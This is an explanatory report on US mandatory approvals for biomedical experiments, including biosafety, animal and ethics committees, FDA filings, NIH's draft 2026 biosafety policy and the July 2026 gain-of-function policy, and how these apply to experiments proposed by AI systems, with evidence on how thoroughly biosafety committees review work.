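# Mandatory human sign-offs in regulated experimental science, and what they mean for experiments proposed by AI

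## What are the mandatory sign-offs on experiments, and what question does AI raise about them?

In biomedical research, some experiments may not start until a committee, an official or a named professional has approved them, and a regulator may disregard the results of others if the right person did not sign. Each such approval or signature is a sign-off. The main ones in the United States cover genetically modified material, live animals, human volunteers, the safety studies that drug companies send to regulators, and the manufacture of medicines. They developed separately. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, issued its laboratory rules in 1978 and its rules on ethics boards in 1981, and the Department of Agriculture's regulation on animal committees dates from 1989. Some sign-offs are required by a statute and the regulations made under it, others only by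 conditions attached to government research funding.

Scientists tend to call all of this "approval", but the requirements do different things. Some sign-offs give permission before work starts. Good laboratory practice governs how a laboratory runs and records a study, and good manufacturing practice ends in the release of a particular batch of a drug. A laboratory can have every permission and still produce data that FDA will not accept, and recording a study flawlessly does not authorize anyone to inject a volunteer.

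### Permission before the work starts

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) decides whether a laboratory may do certain work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, which is genetic material that people have spliced together or made chemically. It also approves the containment level, the set of precautions that runs from biosafety level 1 (lowest) to 4. Its authority comes from conditions on research funding. If an institution receives support for any such work from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, the guidelines of NIH (2024) cover all such work there, whoever pays for it. An institution that breaks them can lose its NIH funds or have to get NIH's prior approval for every project of this kind. A company that takes no NIH money mostly falls outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines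 with a wider policy that would also cover unmodified pathogens, toxins and prions, again as a condition of funding.

An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) reviews work on live animals under the Animal Welfare Act. It reviews a protocol, the written description of planned work, which usually covers many experiments. *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, a regulation in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of federal rules), requires at least three members, including a veterinarian and someone with no other tie to the facility. The committee must determine that the procedures avoid or minimize pain and distress, that the investigator has considered alternatives to painful procedures, and that the work does not needlessly duplicate earlier experiments. Scientific design is largely outside its review because, with narrow exceptions,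 the regulation gives it no power to "prescribe methods or set standards" for the research itself.

The Animal Welfare Act does not cover mice and rats bred for research, the most common laboratory mammals. The committee's authority over experiments on them comes from the Public Health Service Policy, which institutions must follow if they accept federal health research money.

An institutional review board (IRB), which most other countries call a research ethics committee, decides whether a study on people may go ahead. For drug trials, its authority comes from an FDA regulation. Under the eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards*, a trial that needs a prior filing with FDA may not begin until a board has approved it, and the board must review it again at least once a year. The board has at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific and at least one from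 outside the institution. To approve a study, the board must find, among other things, that it minimizes risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that investigators will obtain informed consent.

The sponsor, the company or person responsible for a trial, submits an investigational new drug application (IND) to FDA. It describes the trial plan, the results from animals and how the drug is made. According to the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the sponsor may not begin the trial until the IND is in effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an IND takes effect thirty days after FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order not to proceed. FDA can therefore sign off on a first trial in people by not objecting for thirty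 days, without explicitly approving it.

An institution's officials may block work that its animal committee (IACUC) or ethics board (IRB) has approved, but the regulations do not let them approve work that the committee or board has not approved.

### Rules on conduct, and release of a product

Good laboratory practice (GLP) rules apply to laboratory safety studies that support a filing with FDA, and are meant to ensure that an inspector can trust the data. They require no outside committee or application for permission. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023) requires the laboratory's management to name a study director, a scientist or other professional with overall responsibility for the study. The study officially begins when the director signs the protocol and ends when they sign the final report. A quality assurance unit,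 which cannot include the study director, checks the work. If the laboratory refuses an inspection, FDA will not consider the study in support of an application. The rules don't cover "basic exploratory studies", which test whether a substance has any potential use, so they don't apply to most of a discovery laboratory's work.

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) governs how companies make, test and release medicines. In commercial production, a quality control unit must sign off. The eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives it authority to approve or reject every drug product and its ingredients, containers and labels. Most drugs made for a first-in-human trial are exempt from that detailed regulation but still fall under the statute, which treats a drug as adulterated if its manufacture does not conform to good practice. For these early batches, FDA's nonbinding *CGMP for Phase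 1 Investigational Drugs* (2008) recommends that somebody independent of manufacturing review the records and release or reject each batch. In a very small operation, FDA accepts that the person who made the drug may also release it.

### Who decides, and how many of them

A committee can approve an experiment through quite different processes. In full-committee review, a quorum must meet and a majority of the members present must approve. In delegated review, one or a few members decide on the committee's behalf.

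For animal protocols, the delegated route is called designated member review. Every committee member receives a list of the proposals and can demand a full meeting on any of them. If nobody does, the chair picks at least one qualified member to review the protocol. Slides from FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, describe designated member review as the default in the regulations and cite a 2018 report in which 66% of institutions used it as their default. IRBs have a similar procedure, expedited review, for minor changes and for listed kinds of research that carry no more than minimal risk. In both systems, delegated reviewers can approve a proposal, require changes or send it to the full committee, but only a committee meeting can reject it.

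In administrative review, staff check that a form is complete, or record a new phone number or a change in laboratory personnel. No committee member judges the research. Animal programs also have an intermediate process, veterinary verification and consultation, in which a veterinarian confirms that a change to an approved protocol, such as a different painkiller, fits a policy the committee has already adopted.

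An exempt experiment falls outside a review requirement because of how the rules define their scope, and no committee has judged that particular experiment to be safe. An approved experiment is one that somebody with authority was supposed to examine, and allowed. Exemption from one requirement does not remove the others. For example, a drug intended only for test tubes or laboratory animals is exempt from the IND rules, but the animal work may still need IACUC review. The NIH guidelines also contain a category that is neither exempt nor approved in advance, in which the researcher notifies the IBC when the work starts and need not wait for an answer.

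### One protein, from computer to volunteer

Take an invented case. A university laboratory with NIH grants uses an AI system to design a protein that blocks an inflammatory signal.

No sign-off applies when an AI system generates ten thousand candidate sequences and a second program ranks them. Under the NIH guidelines, research starts when someone introduces recombinant or synthetic genetic material into organisms, cells or viruses, and a file of sequences contains no such material.

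The laboratory then orders DNA for the best two hundred candidates and puts it into a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, and later into cultured human cells, to see which proteins fold and bind. Much of this is exempt, because the guidelines list *E. coli* K-12 and tissue culture among their exemptions, with exceptions for riskier material. If the researchers use a disabled virus to carry the genes into the cells, they may need IBC approval. But they may well hold one already, written for a class of viruses and inserted genes and not for this protein. The AI system can then propose a new variant every day, and a robot can test it, without any committee member hearing of it. (The draft NIH policy would let a single IBC member approve work with well-characterized cell lines, so some experiments that are now exempt could come to need a delegated approval.)

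Twelve proteins advance to tests in mice, which the laboratory's IACUC must approve. The protocol must give the species and approximate number of animals, explain why the work needs animals, and describe everything that will happen to them. The committee must review it completely at least every three years. The laboratory may already have a protocol that covers injecting candidate proteins like these into this kind of mouse. A significant change to that protocol, such as a more painful procedure, needs an amendment, which the committee or its delegate must approve before the change is made. The IBC does not need to review this step if the injections contain only purified protein. GLP does not apply because the laboratory is still finding out whether the proteins do anything useful. If a private company took no federal health money and used only purpose-bred mice, federal rules would not require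 it to have an animal committee for this work.

A start-up licenses the one surviving protein and hires a contract laboratory to give rising doses to rats and monkeys. This is the formal safety study, and the start-up must tell the contractor that GLP applies. The contractor's IACUC has to approve the animal work, which falls under the Animal Welfare Act because it uses monkeys. The study director signs the protocol. That signature covers only this study, whereas the mouse approval allowed the university to test multiple proteins in succession.

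Manufacture for the trial comes under GMP. Someone reviews the production records and test results, then releases or rejects the batch. If the NIH guidelines bind the manufacturer or sponsor, an IBC may also have to give approval again at this stage, because the guidelines require it for many cultures of modified cells above ten liters.

The start-up needs an IND in effect and an IRB's approval of the trial before the first volunteer receives a dose. FDA's review at this stage concentrates on the volunteers' safety, and in later phases it also covers the trial's scientific quality. If the AI system had instead designed messenger RNA that makes the volunteers' own cells produce the protein, the trial would count as human gene transfer, and at an institution under the NIH guidelines it would also need an IBC's approval.

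Most of what the AI system chose in this story, it chose before any committee had to decide anything.

### The question about AI

An experiment is AI-proposed if an AI system chose its hypothesis, design or settings, regardless of who or what carries it out. It needs the same sign-offs as an experiment proposed by a person, because the requirements depend on the material, the animal, the volunteer or the intended use of the data. NIH's draft policy comes closest to an exception, though the organism still triggers the review. The policy gives "organisms generated by synthetic biology in conjunction with artificial intelligence" as an example of a novel agent, and a novel agent with no recommended containment level would need approval from both NIH and the IBC.

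If AI systems propose experiments faster than people can judge them, a laboratory that has a person approve each one will spend much of its time waiting, and a competitor that doesn't require human approval will get ahead. This would create steady pressure to drop human approval. Do the legal requirements prevent that, and how much time do they add?

The answer depends partly on how many of the experiments an AI system might propose need anyone's approval, and how many fit under an approval that a committee gave long before. It also depends on what the people who sign judge. An IBC weighs hazard and an IACUC weighs the treatment of animals, so a laboratory could satisfy both without anyone having asked whether the AI system's experiment was worth running. An approval delays a project only if it lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the project's finishing date. A committee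 that takes six weeks delays nothing if the reagents take eight. The requirements can also change. NIH can rewrite a condition of funding, as it is now doing, and FDA can amend a regulation, so whether the requirements would survive a strong economic reason to change them is a separate question from what they are today.

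## Which biological experiments need a biosafety committee's approval?

In the United States, whether an experiment needs approval from an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) depends mainly on what genetic material the laboratory puts into which organism. The April 2024 edition of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines divides experiments with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA into six categories, named after the sections that define them, III-A to III-F. A III-A experiment needs approval from both the director of NIH and the IBC. A III-F experiment is exempt, and the laboratory does not have to tell the IBC about it.

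The categories rely on a ranking of microorganisms by risk group. Organisms in Risk Group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults. Those in Risk Group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable or preventable. Those in Risk Groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease, but treatment or prevention may exist for group 3 and usually does not for group 4. An organism's risk group often has the same number as the containment level, which sets the precautions for working with it, but not always. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", and a committee can require stricter containment if the researchers plan something riskier than growing the organism in a dish. The committee generally needs NIH's consent to allow weaker containment.

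An IBC has at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. Under the current guidelines, the full committee must review any experiment that needs its approval. No member may approve one on the committee's behalf, as a comparison table that NIH (2026) issued with its draft policy confirms.

### The six categories

Section III-A covers only experiments that deliberately give a microorganism resistance to a drug, if the microorganism is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the resistance could make a disease harder to control in people, animals or crops. The investigator applies to NIH, which publishes the proposal in the Federal Register for at least fifteen days of public comment. NIH then decides and sets the containment conditions, and the IBC must also approve the experiment. NIH has allowed two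 University of Florida researchers to put a gene for tetracycline resistance into *Porphyromonas gingivalis*, a bacterium involved in gum disease, at biosafety level 2.

Section III-B mostly covers cloning genes for toxins so potent that a dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight kills half the animals that receive it, such as tetanus toxin. NIH's Office of Science Policy sets the containment after consulting experts, and the IBC must approve the experiment, but there is no public comment period. The office can also clear a drug-resistance experiment under III-B if it finds no substantive difference from one that the director has already approved.

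Section III-C covers human gene transfer, which means deliberately putting recombinant or synthetic genetic material into research participants. Synthetic material counts if it is longer than 100 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), can permanently alter the genome, can replicate in a cell, or can be read by the cell to make RNA or protein. The typical case is a trial of a gene therapy for an inherited disease. The IBC at the trial site must approve the trial, and it reviews biosafety questions such as whether patients might shed a virus. A doctor who treats one patient with an experimental product under FDA's expanded-access rules does not need IBC approval.

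Section III-D contains the experiments that an IBC alone must approve before they start. They include:

- modifying an organism in Risk Groups 2 to 4, or moving its DNA into a harmless microbe
- using viruses in cell culture together with a helper system, which supplies functions that a disabled virus lacks
- many experiments on genetically modified animals and some on plants
- growing more than ten liters of culture
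- engineering influenza viruses
- working with gene drives, genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows

A laboratory needs a biosafety committee's approval to add a gene for a fluorescent protein to *Salmonella* so that it can follow the bacteria under a microscope. The investigator signs a registration document that gives the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the host and the vector (the carrier that brings the DNA in), any foreign protein the laboratory will try to produce, and the containment conditions. None of these items concerns who or what chose the sequence. The investigator has to take later changes back to the committee, and the guidelines give a new source of DNA or a new host and vector as examples. Swapping one variant of a protein for another is a smaller change than either, so a registration can cover many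 AI-proposed variants if the investigator describes the inserted sequences broadly enough.

Experiments that fit none of the other categories fall into Section III-E. The investigator files the same document but may start work that day, and the committee still reviews the experiment afterwards. Engineering a harmless soil bacterium with genes from other harmless bacteria is an ordinary example, unless an exemption applies.

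Section III-F lists the exempt experiments, including copying a harmless human gene in *E. coli* K-12, which molecular biologists do routinely.

If an experiment fits more than one description and one of them is in III-A, III-B or III-C, the stricter rule applies. But if an experiment fits both III-F and either III-D or III-E, it is exempt. The exceptions written into each exemption are therefore important, because they keep hazardous experiments from escaping review.

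### What is exempt, and who decides

Section III-F lists eight exemptions. One covers synthetic nucleic acids that meet three conditions: they cannot replicate, or generate anything that can replicate, in any living cell; they are not designed to make a stable genetic change; and they do not produce a toxin in the III-B range of potency. They lose the exemption if researchers give them to people in a way that counts as human gene transfer. Many short synthetic strands meet all three conditions, but a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide, fails the first.

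Another exemption covers DNA and RNA that are not inside an organism, cell or virus, unless someone has packaged them to get through cell membranes. It includes cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a tube of cell extract. An automated laboratory can therefore test AI-designed proteins this way without contacting an IBC.

Five more exemptions cover natural DNA, such as an exact copy of a sequence from a single natural source, or DNA that a species already carries and that stays within that species. They do not cover a sequence that an AI system has composed and that does not exist in nature.

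The last exemption covers classes of experiment that the NIH director has judged to pose no significant risk to health or the environment. Appendix C of the guidelines lists them:

- cells in tissue culture, if the added material contains less than half the genome of any virus that infects animals, plants or fungi
- *E. coli* K-12, two species of *Saccharomyces* yeast, laboratory-adapted strains of the yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis*, and strains of two *Bacillus* species that have all but lost the ability to form spores
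- DNA that certain bacteria carry outside their chromosomes, if it stays within a listed group of species
- buying or transferring genetically modified rodents that need only biosafety level 1, and some breeding of such rodents

For the microbes and cell cultures, the exemption does not cover genes for toxins that harm vertebrates, or DNA from Risk Group 3 or 4 organisms and certain restricted pathogens. It also excludes microbial cultures above about ten liters and gene drives in yeast.

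These exceptions work less well for a protein that an AI system has designed from scratch than for DNA from a known organism, where they work well, because the protein has no source organism with a risk group to look up. NIH tells investigators and committees to consider what a sequence is likely to do as well as where it came from, and to assume at first that a borrowed sequence will behave as it did in its original host. For a sequence with no original host, they have only the predicted function, and that prediction may come from the same software that designed it.

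Only the NIH director can create a new class of exemption, after public notice and comment, although any investigator may petition for one. Under the guidelines, an investigator can decide that an experiment belongs to an existing class without anyone checking, because exempt work needs no registration. Institutions may be stricter. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells investigators to register an experiment if they are unsure of its category. North Dakota State University's *NIH Guidelines Resource* requires researchers to submit even exempt studies to the IBC for review.

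### Four AI-proposed experiments

Suppose that an AI system proposes four experiments to a laboratory at a university with NIH funding for this kind of work.

**A protein variant in *E. coli*.** A laboratory puts the gene for a new enzyme variant on an ordinary plasmid and grows it in a standard strain. The experiment is exempt if the strain derives from K-12. Many laboratories produce proteins in BL21, which derives from *E. coli* B and is not covered by the exemption. A laboratory using BL21 has to file a registration on the day it starts, but it does not have to wait for an answer. If the gene came from a Risk Group 3 organism, the committee would have to approve the experiment before it starts.

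**A lentiviral screen in human cells.** A lentiviral vector is a disabled virus, usually derived from HIV, that carries genes into cells. In a screen, researchers use it to make thousands of different genetic changes and see which ones matter. Tissue culture is often exempt, but the exemption does not cover DNA from Risk Group 3, where NIH places HIV. A laboratory that uses a helper system to produce the virus needs approval in advance. A laboratory that only handles the disabled virus may just need to notify the committee when it starts, if it can show that its cells contain no helper. Letting an AI system choose which genes to target does not usually change the category. However, the guidelines call for special care in choosing containment when an inserted gene, such as one that promotes cancer, could make the vector more harmful.

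Work with **a modified Risk Group 2 virus** needs the committee's prior approval and is usually done at biosafety level 2. The purpose of the modification can move the work to a stricter category. For instance, if the change would make the virus resistant to a useful drug, the NIH director may have to approve it.

Whether a laboratory must wait for approval to create a **new transgenic mouse** depends on the containment level the mouse needs. NIH's *FAQs for Research on Genetically Modified (Transgenic) Animals* (2019) places rodents that need only biosafety level 1 under III-E, so the laboratory can start when it files. Rodents that need a higher level fall under III-D, and the laboratory must wait for approval. Crossing two existing biosafety level 1 strains to get the new one is exempt, provided neither parent carries more than half of a foreign virus's genome or one particular type of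 viral control sequence. In all three cases, the animal committee (IACUC) must approve the use of the mice.

So two of the four can normally begin without waiting for the IBC, and a third sometimes can.

### NIH's draft replacement

NIH published its draft policy on August 19, 2026. The draft defines its scope by biohazards, while the present rules define theirs by a technique, the making of recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. It would cover laboratory research that involves a "known or potential risk to human health" and at least one of the following: natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, toxins and prions, or cells and organisms that contain any of these. Genetically modified plants would no longer be covered. The policy would apply to any institution that receives NIH money for any purpose, not just for recombinant or synthetic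 nucleic acid research.

The six categories would become three tiers of oversight. The strictest tier would require approval from both NIH and the IBC. It would cover emerging, novel or animal-derived agents that have no risk group or containment level in the federal biosafety manual, as well as first requests to handle a Risk Group 3 or 4 agent under lower containment than usual.

Experiments in the middle tier need full-committee review. This tier includes natural Risk Group 3 and 4 agents, prions, the most dangerous toxins, and genetically modified organisms that the policy does not place elsewhere. It also includes some clinical trials, but fewer than now, because the draft lists only products that can shed, replicate or integrate into the genome, products that require riskier handling, and natural pathogens of Risk Group 2 or above. A trial of a messenger RNA product that fits none of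 these categories would apparently no longer need IBC review.

The lowest tier would become eligible for delegated review by one IBC member or a small group. They could approve work with natural Risk Group 2 agents, genetically modified Risk Group 1 agents, well-characterized cell lines, less dangerous toxins, and transgenic organisms at biosafety level 1. Viral vectors would qualify if they carry only low-risk genes and cannot replicate or integrate. The same reviewers could approve minor amendments to protocols that the full committee has already passed, and could refer anything they were unsure about to the committee.

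Approvals would last at most three years, after which the investigator would have to submit a new registration for review. The current guidelines call only for periodic review. During the approval period, the laboratory would need approval before making any change that might affect the original safety assessment.

The draft would add red tape for some experiments, although NIH presents it as "removing red tape for low-risk research". It has no list of exemptions and no category that lets an investigator begin upon filing a notice. Its definition of genetic modification includes putting into a cell any nucleic acid that the cell can transcribe or translate, which covers an ordinary plasmid in *E. coli* K-12. K-12 work therefore seems to belong with "genetically modified RG1 biological agents" in the delegated tier.

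The wording can be read another way. The draft defines a biological agent as a microbe that causes human disease, and Risk Group 1 consists of organisms that do not, so "RG1 biological agents" is nearly a contradiction. An institution could also argue that a harmless enzyme in K-12 poses no potential risk to human health and is therefore outside the policy. But if that argument held for all such work, the entries for modified Risk Group 1 agents and well-characterized cell lines would cover little. NIH more likely means to include much of what is now exempt. On that reading, the four experiments would be treated as follows.

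| Experiment | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Protein variant in *E. coli* K-12 | Exempt | Delegated approval before starting |
| The same variant in BL21 | Notice at the start | Delegated approval before starting |
| Lentiviral screen in human cells | Committee approval, or notice if there is no helper system | Committee approval, because the vector integrates |
| Modified Risk Group 2 virus | Committee approval | Committee approval |
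| New transgenic mouse, biosafety level 1 | Notice at the start, or exempt if bred from suitable strains | Delegated approval before starting |

None of these experiments would start sooner than it does now, though later minor amendments might be approved faster. The new approvals would slow an AI-driven laboratory less if it could write its registration broadly. The laboratory would wait only once if a single delegated approval covered a whole family of proteins for three years, but it would wait repeatedly if a cautious institution required an amendment for every new fold or function.

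The draft mentions AI in its strictest tier, in an example of a novel agent. NIH defines a novel agent as a deliberately designed agent or organism that does not exist in nature. Read alone, this definition could cover a K-12 bacterium that carries one AI-designed gene, and then even routine protein-engineering projects would need a ruling from NIH. NIH probably does not intend this. The passage on the IBC's duties refers to novel "biological agents", which the draft defines as causing human disease. An AI-designed virus that could infect people would be a much clearer case. The IBC would have to send NIH its own risk assessment with a full description of the agent and the planned experiments, and could not approve the work until NIH had set the containment level. The draft sets no deadline for NIH to respond.

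The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy by early December. The new rules are to take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text, so the current categories will apply until at least June 2027.

### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

A separate federal policy can prohibit funding for an experiment that an IBC would have been willing to approve. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bars federal money for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. It replaces a 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens and moves from lists of agents to a judgment of risk. Research falls under the ban if it uses an agent capable of causing harm, if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and if the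 result could seriously damage public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The outcomes are:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful
2. disrupting immunity, or the effectiveness of a vaccine, against it
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other countermeasures, or harder to detect
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or its ability to spread
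5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Research that "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes, with similarly serious consequences, is potential gain-of-function research. It can receive federal money only after an independent review body confirms that it does not meet the definition of the prohibited kind. Under the policy, an outcome is potential if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy does not define how likely an outcome must be before the risk counts as "substantial", although this can decide whether a project goes to review or is ineligible for funding. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), an item in the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest, reported that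 even some scientists who favor tighter regulation feared the vague wording would complicate the rules.

Before applying for federal funds, the investigator must state in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. If it might, the investigator and an institutional review entity, a local group of at least five experts, prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. This group is separate from the IBC, though institutions may put IBC members on it. If the agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and the review entity add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The independent body then makes a recommendation to the agency, with a target of 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable". An expedited route for public emergencies and critical national security work takes 30 days or less. The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements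 in which investigators said the policy did not apply.

The duty continues after a project is funded. If a project comes to meet the definition of potential gain-of-function research and has not had the independent review, the investigator must halt it and inform the funding agency. If the work may meet the definition of the prohibited kind, the investigator must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognize and report such work can lead to a loss of eligibility for federal life-science funds for up to five years. When an AI system keeps proposing the next experiment on a pathogen, this duty is heavier than the one under the NIH guidelines. A registration under the guidelines describes the materials, and an investigator can write it once. Whether the July policy applies depends on what an experiment is likely to produce, which can change with each proposal even when the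 virus, the cells and the equipment stay the same.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to use that research to create or modify an agent, if the result would meet either definition. A university group therefore does not need the independent review to run a model that designs altered viruses, but does need it before using federal funds to build one that might have any of the seven properties. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology are developing together. Institutions that receive no federal funds are only encouraged to set up equivalent oversight.

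Much of this system is not yet in place. Agencies had until October 18, 2026, to establish the independent review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up their local review entities. An earlier executive order suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function, and the suspension lasts until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review bodies exist.

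## How closely do oversight committees examine what they approve?

Each institution appoints and runs its own biosafety committee (IBC), and the committees differ greatly in how much they examine. The evidence comes mostly from requests for documents, surveys in which committees described themselves, and accounts of individual meetings. No one seems to have tested how often these committees notice mistakes in proposals. For animal committees (IACUCs), researchers have at least compared the decisions of different committees on the same protocol.

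### Committees that existed on paper

In 2004 Edward Hammond faxed 390 IBCs to ask for their meeting minutes, which institutions must give to anyone who asks. Hammond directed the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group concerned with biological weapons, and was looking for information about weapons research. Many universities declined to share their minutes and some did not seem to have an active committee, according to *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), an article in the online science magazine Undark. In 2006 he tried again with every institution that had an IBC registered with NIH. The Sunshine Project (2006) gave them about six weeks to reply and warned that it would complain to NIH about any committee that did not answer.

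Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, gave a congressional subcommittee a long list of committees that hardly functioned. Among them were these:

- Utah State University told him that its committee had approved at least 48 protocols before anyone had organized the committee. Its first meeting was an emergency one, called after his request arrived.
- The University of Georgia's committee was responsible for a federal poultry laboratory where scientists had recreated genes of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. It had not reviewed those experiments.
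- At North Carolina State University, the outgoing chair wrote that he alone had reviewed and approved the previous year's protocols.
- AlphaVax, a company with about $42 million in NIH grants, recorded in July 2006 that its committee had "met and reviewed" an amendment. The committee had not met since May 2003.

A committee could review the work and still reach the wrong decision. The committee at the University of Wisconsin–Madison approved experiments at biosafety level 3 with complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus. The guidelines required level 4 because the researchers had not made the copies permanently incapable of producing live virus. NIH funded the work and, according to Hammond, did not detect the problem.

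Hammond was an advocate who picked out the worst cases, which are now about twenty years old. Still, many are based on what the institutions themselves told him or could not produce.

He also took 100 of the institutions that answered in 2006, all with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or above, and searched their minutes for a review of each federal grant that seemed to need such a laboratory. He could identify no such grants at 32 of them. At the other 68, the minutes showed a review of every grant at 2 institutions, of at least half at 11, of fewer than half at 28 and of none at 27.

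Hammond told Congress that he could not fully match grants to reviews at 98% of the institutions, but that figure includes the 32 with nothing to match. A missing match also doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the work. He found that 73% of the committees did not routinely name the organisms in their minutes, and 88% did not routinely describe the host and vector, so a careful review could have left no record that he could match to a grant. A third of the committees reviewed only recombinant work, and some of the grants may have been for natural pathogens, which the NIH guidelines do not cover. The comparison does show that an outsider reading the minutes usually could not tell whether a committee had done its job.

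Biosafety professionals found related failings when they surveyed their own field. Raymond Hackney, who managed biological safety at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, surveyed all institutional biosafety committees in 2002 and again in 2007. In his CV, Hackney (2016) describes the purpose as helping the committees fulfill their responsibilities to NIH. Another survey followed in 2010. Undark reports that many of the committees that responded to the three surveys did not train their members, and many used expedited review, without input from the full committee. Both practices violated NIH's requirements. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee.

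Undark doesn't report response rates or what share of committees had these problems. The surveys probably understated the problems, because respondents had little reason to exaggerate their own violations, and a committee that never meets is probably less likely than others to fill in a questionnaire.

The failings the surveys found are not equally serious. An experiment that never reaches the committee gets no review, whereas one competent member may read a protocol more carefully than the full committee would in a meeting. NIH's draft policy proposes delegated review to make biosafety committees (IBCs) more consistent with animal committees and ethics boards (IRBs). This would permit some of the practices that the surveys counted as violations.

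### What happens to a weak committee

NIH sometimes intervenes. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined the IBC at Virginia Tech in 2007. Soon afterwards, NIH concluded that the committee was not functioning properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman later became chair. He told Undark that investigators had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping", and that he had some confrontations when he had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short. He did not yet have tenure, and he needed more senior colleagues to approve it.

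Under Adelman, each protocol ran to 50 to 100 pages and went to members who knew the field, or to someone at another institution if nobody on the committee did. At the meetings, members discussed the researcher's experience and training and the laboratory space to judge whether the researcher could do the experiment safely. They gave the people and the precautions real scrutiny, but nothing in Adelman's description suggests that they asked whether the experiment was a good idea, or that they would have needed to know whether an AI system had thought of it.

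He became convinced that IBCs can be effective if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university. This is one case, told by the person who ran the improved committee. The university has since adopted written rules for the committee, which include two positions for experts in containing research animals (Virginia Tech, 2019). But the NIH guidelines already applied to the university when the committee was rubber-stamping protocols, so a legal or contractual duty to review was not enough to produce a careful review.

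Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of NIH's Office of Science Policy, told Undark that NIH does not audit IBCs because "that isn't really our role as a funder". It works with institutions on problems as they arise. NIH (2014) also offers a checklist that institutions may use to evaluate their own committees. In the original version, NIH (2009) advised institutions to work out what resources the committee would need for training and surveillance as well as for reviewing protocols.

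Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, thinks institutions have enough reason of their own to take safety seriously. A weak committee can lead to trouble in "just too many places", she told Undark, and in her experience weak programs are rare. Her view is plausible where a lapse would lead to an infected worker or a public scandal. It is less convincing where a review never took place and its absence had no visible consequence, the failure Hammond kept finding. Utah State's committee approved protocols for six and a half years without meeting, until a stranger's request for documents prompted it to hold a meeting.

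Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and longtime critic of US biosafety policy, draws the opposite conclusion from Johnson's and wants binding law, enforced by an independent agency other than NIH. He had served for 20 years on the Rutgers IBC, which he says functions well, but he calls the whole "a very uneven system". A more recent white paper based on surveys, interviews and workshops, *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), similarly describes American policy as among the most sophisticated anywhere but its implementation as "fragmented, uneven, and highly dependent on institutional resources and expertise". ABSA International (2026), the main professional association for biosafety specialists, asked NIH to strengthen and professionalize the committees and to define more clearly what it expects of them.

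Some of this unevenness has been measured, but for research that could be misused to cause serious harm, not for IBC review in general. For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), Gillum, Tran and colleagues sent a survey to 1,096 biosafety professionals and IBC contacts, and about half answered. The survey asked whether the respondent's workplace reviews experiments for potential misuse even when federal policy does not require it. About 52% of academic respondents said yes, compared with 28% of those at commercial institutions. Institutions with larger safety teams also reported better channels for reporting violations, but larger teams were more common where the research was riskier, so the survey can't separate the effect of staffing from that of riskier research. IBCs also have less staff support than animal committees. In a 2019 survey, *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional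 Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee to support the IBC, while 86% had one for the animal committee.

### Inside the meetings

In October 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York City area for recent minutes and for permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later, none had sent minutes. An email to one committee's public contact address bounced because the address accepted only approved senders, and another committee never replied. Four institutions eventually sent minutes and invited a reporter to a meeting, and after nearly five months a fifth said its minutes were ready to mail. One of the four was Rockefeller University. When Hammond pressed it in 2004, Rockefeller revealed that its committee had met once in 2003, to review a single project, and that its previous meeting was in 1998.

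Committee members raised specific safety questions at all three meetings that Undark observed. At New York Medical College, members debated whether a study with adeno-associated viruses, which researchers often use to carry genes into cells, belonged at biosafety level 1 or 2. At NYU Langone Health, the committee considered whether a laboratory's precautions were adequate for a strain of the Covid-19 virus adapted to infect mice. At Columbia University, a laboratory wanted to study both SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and a community member asked whether its procedures would keep the two from mingling.

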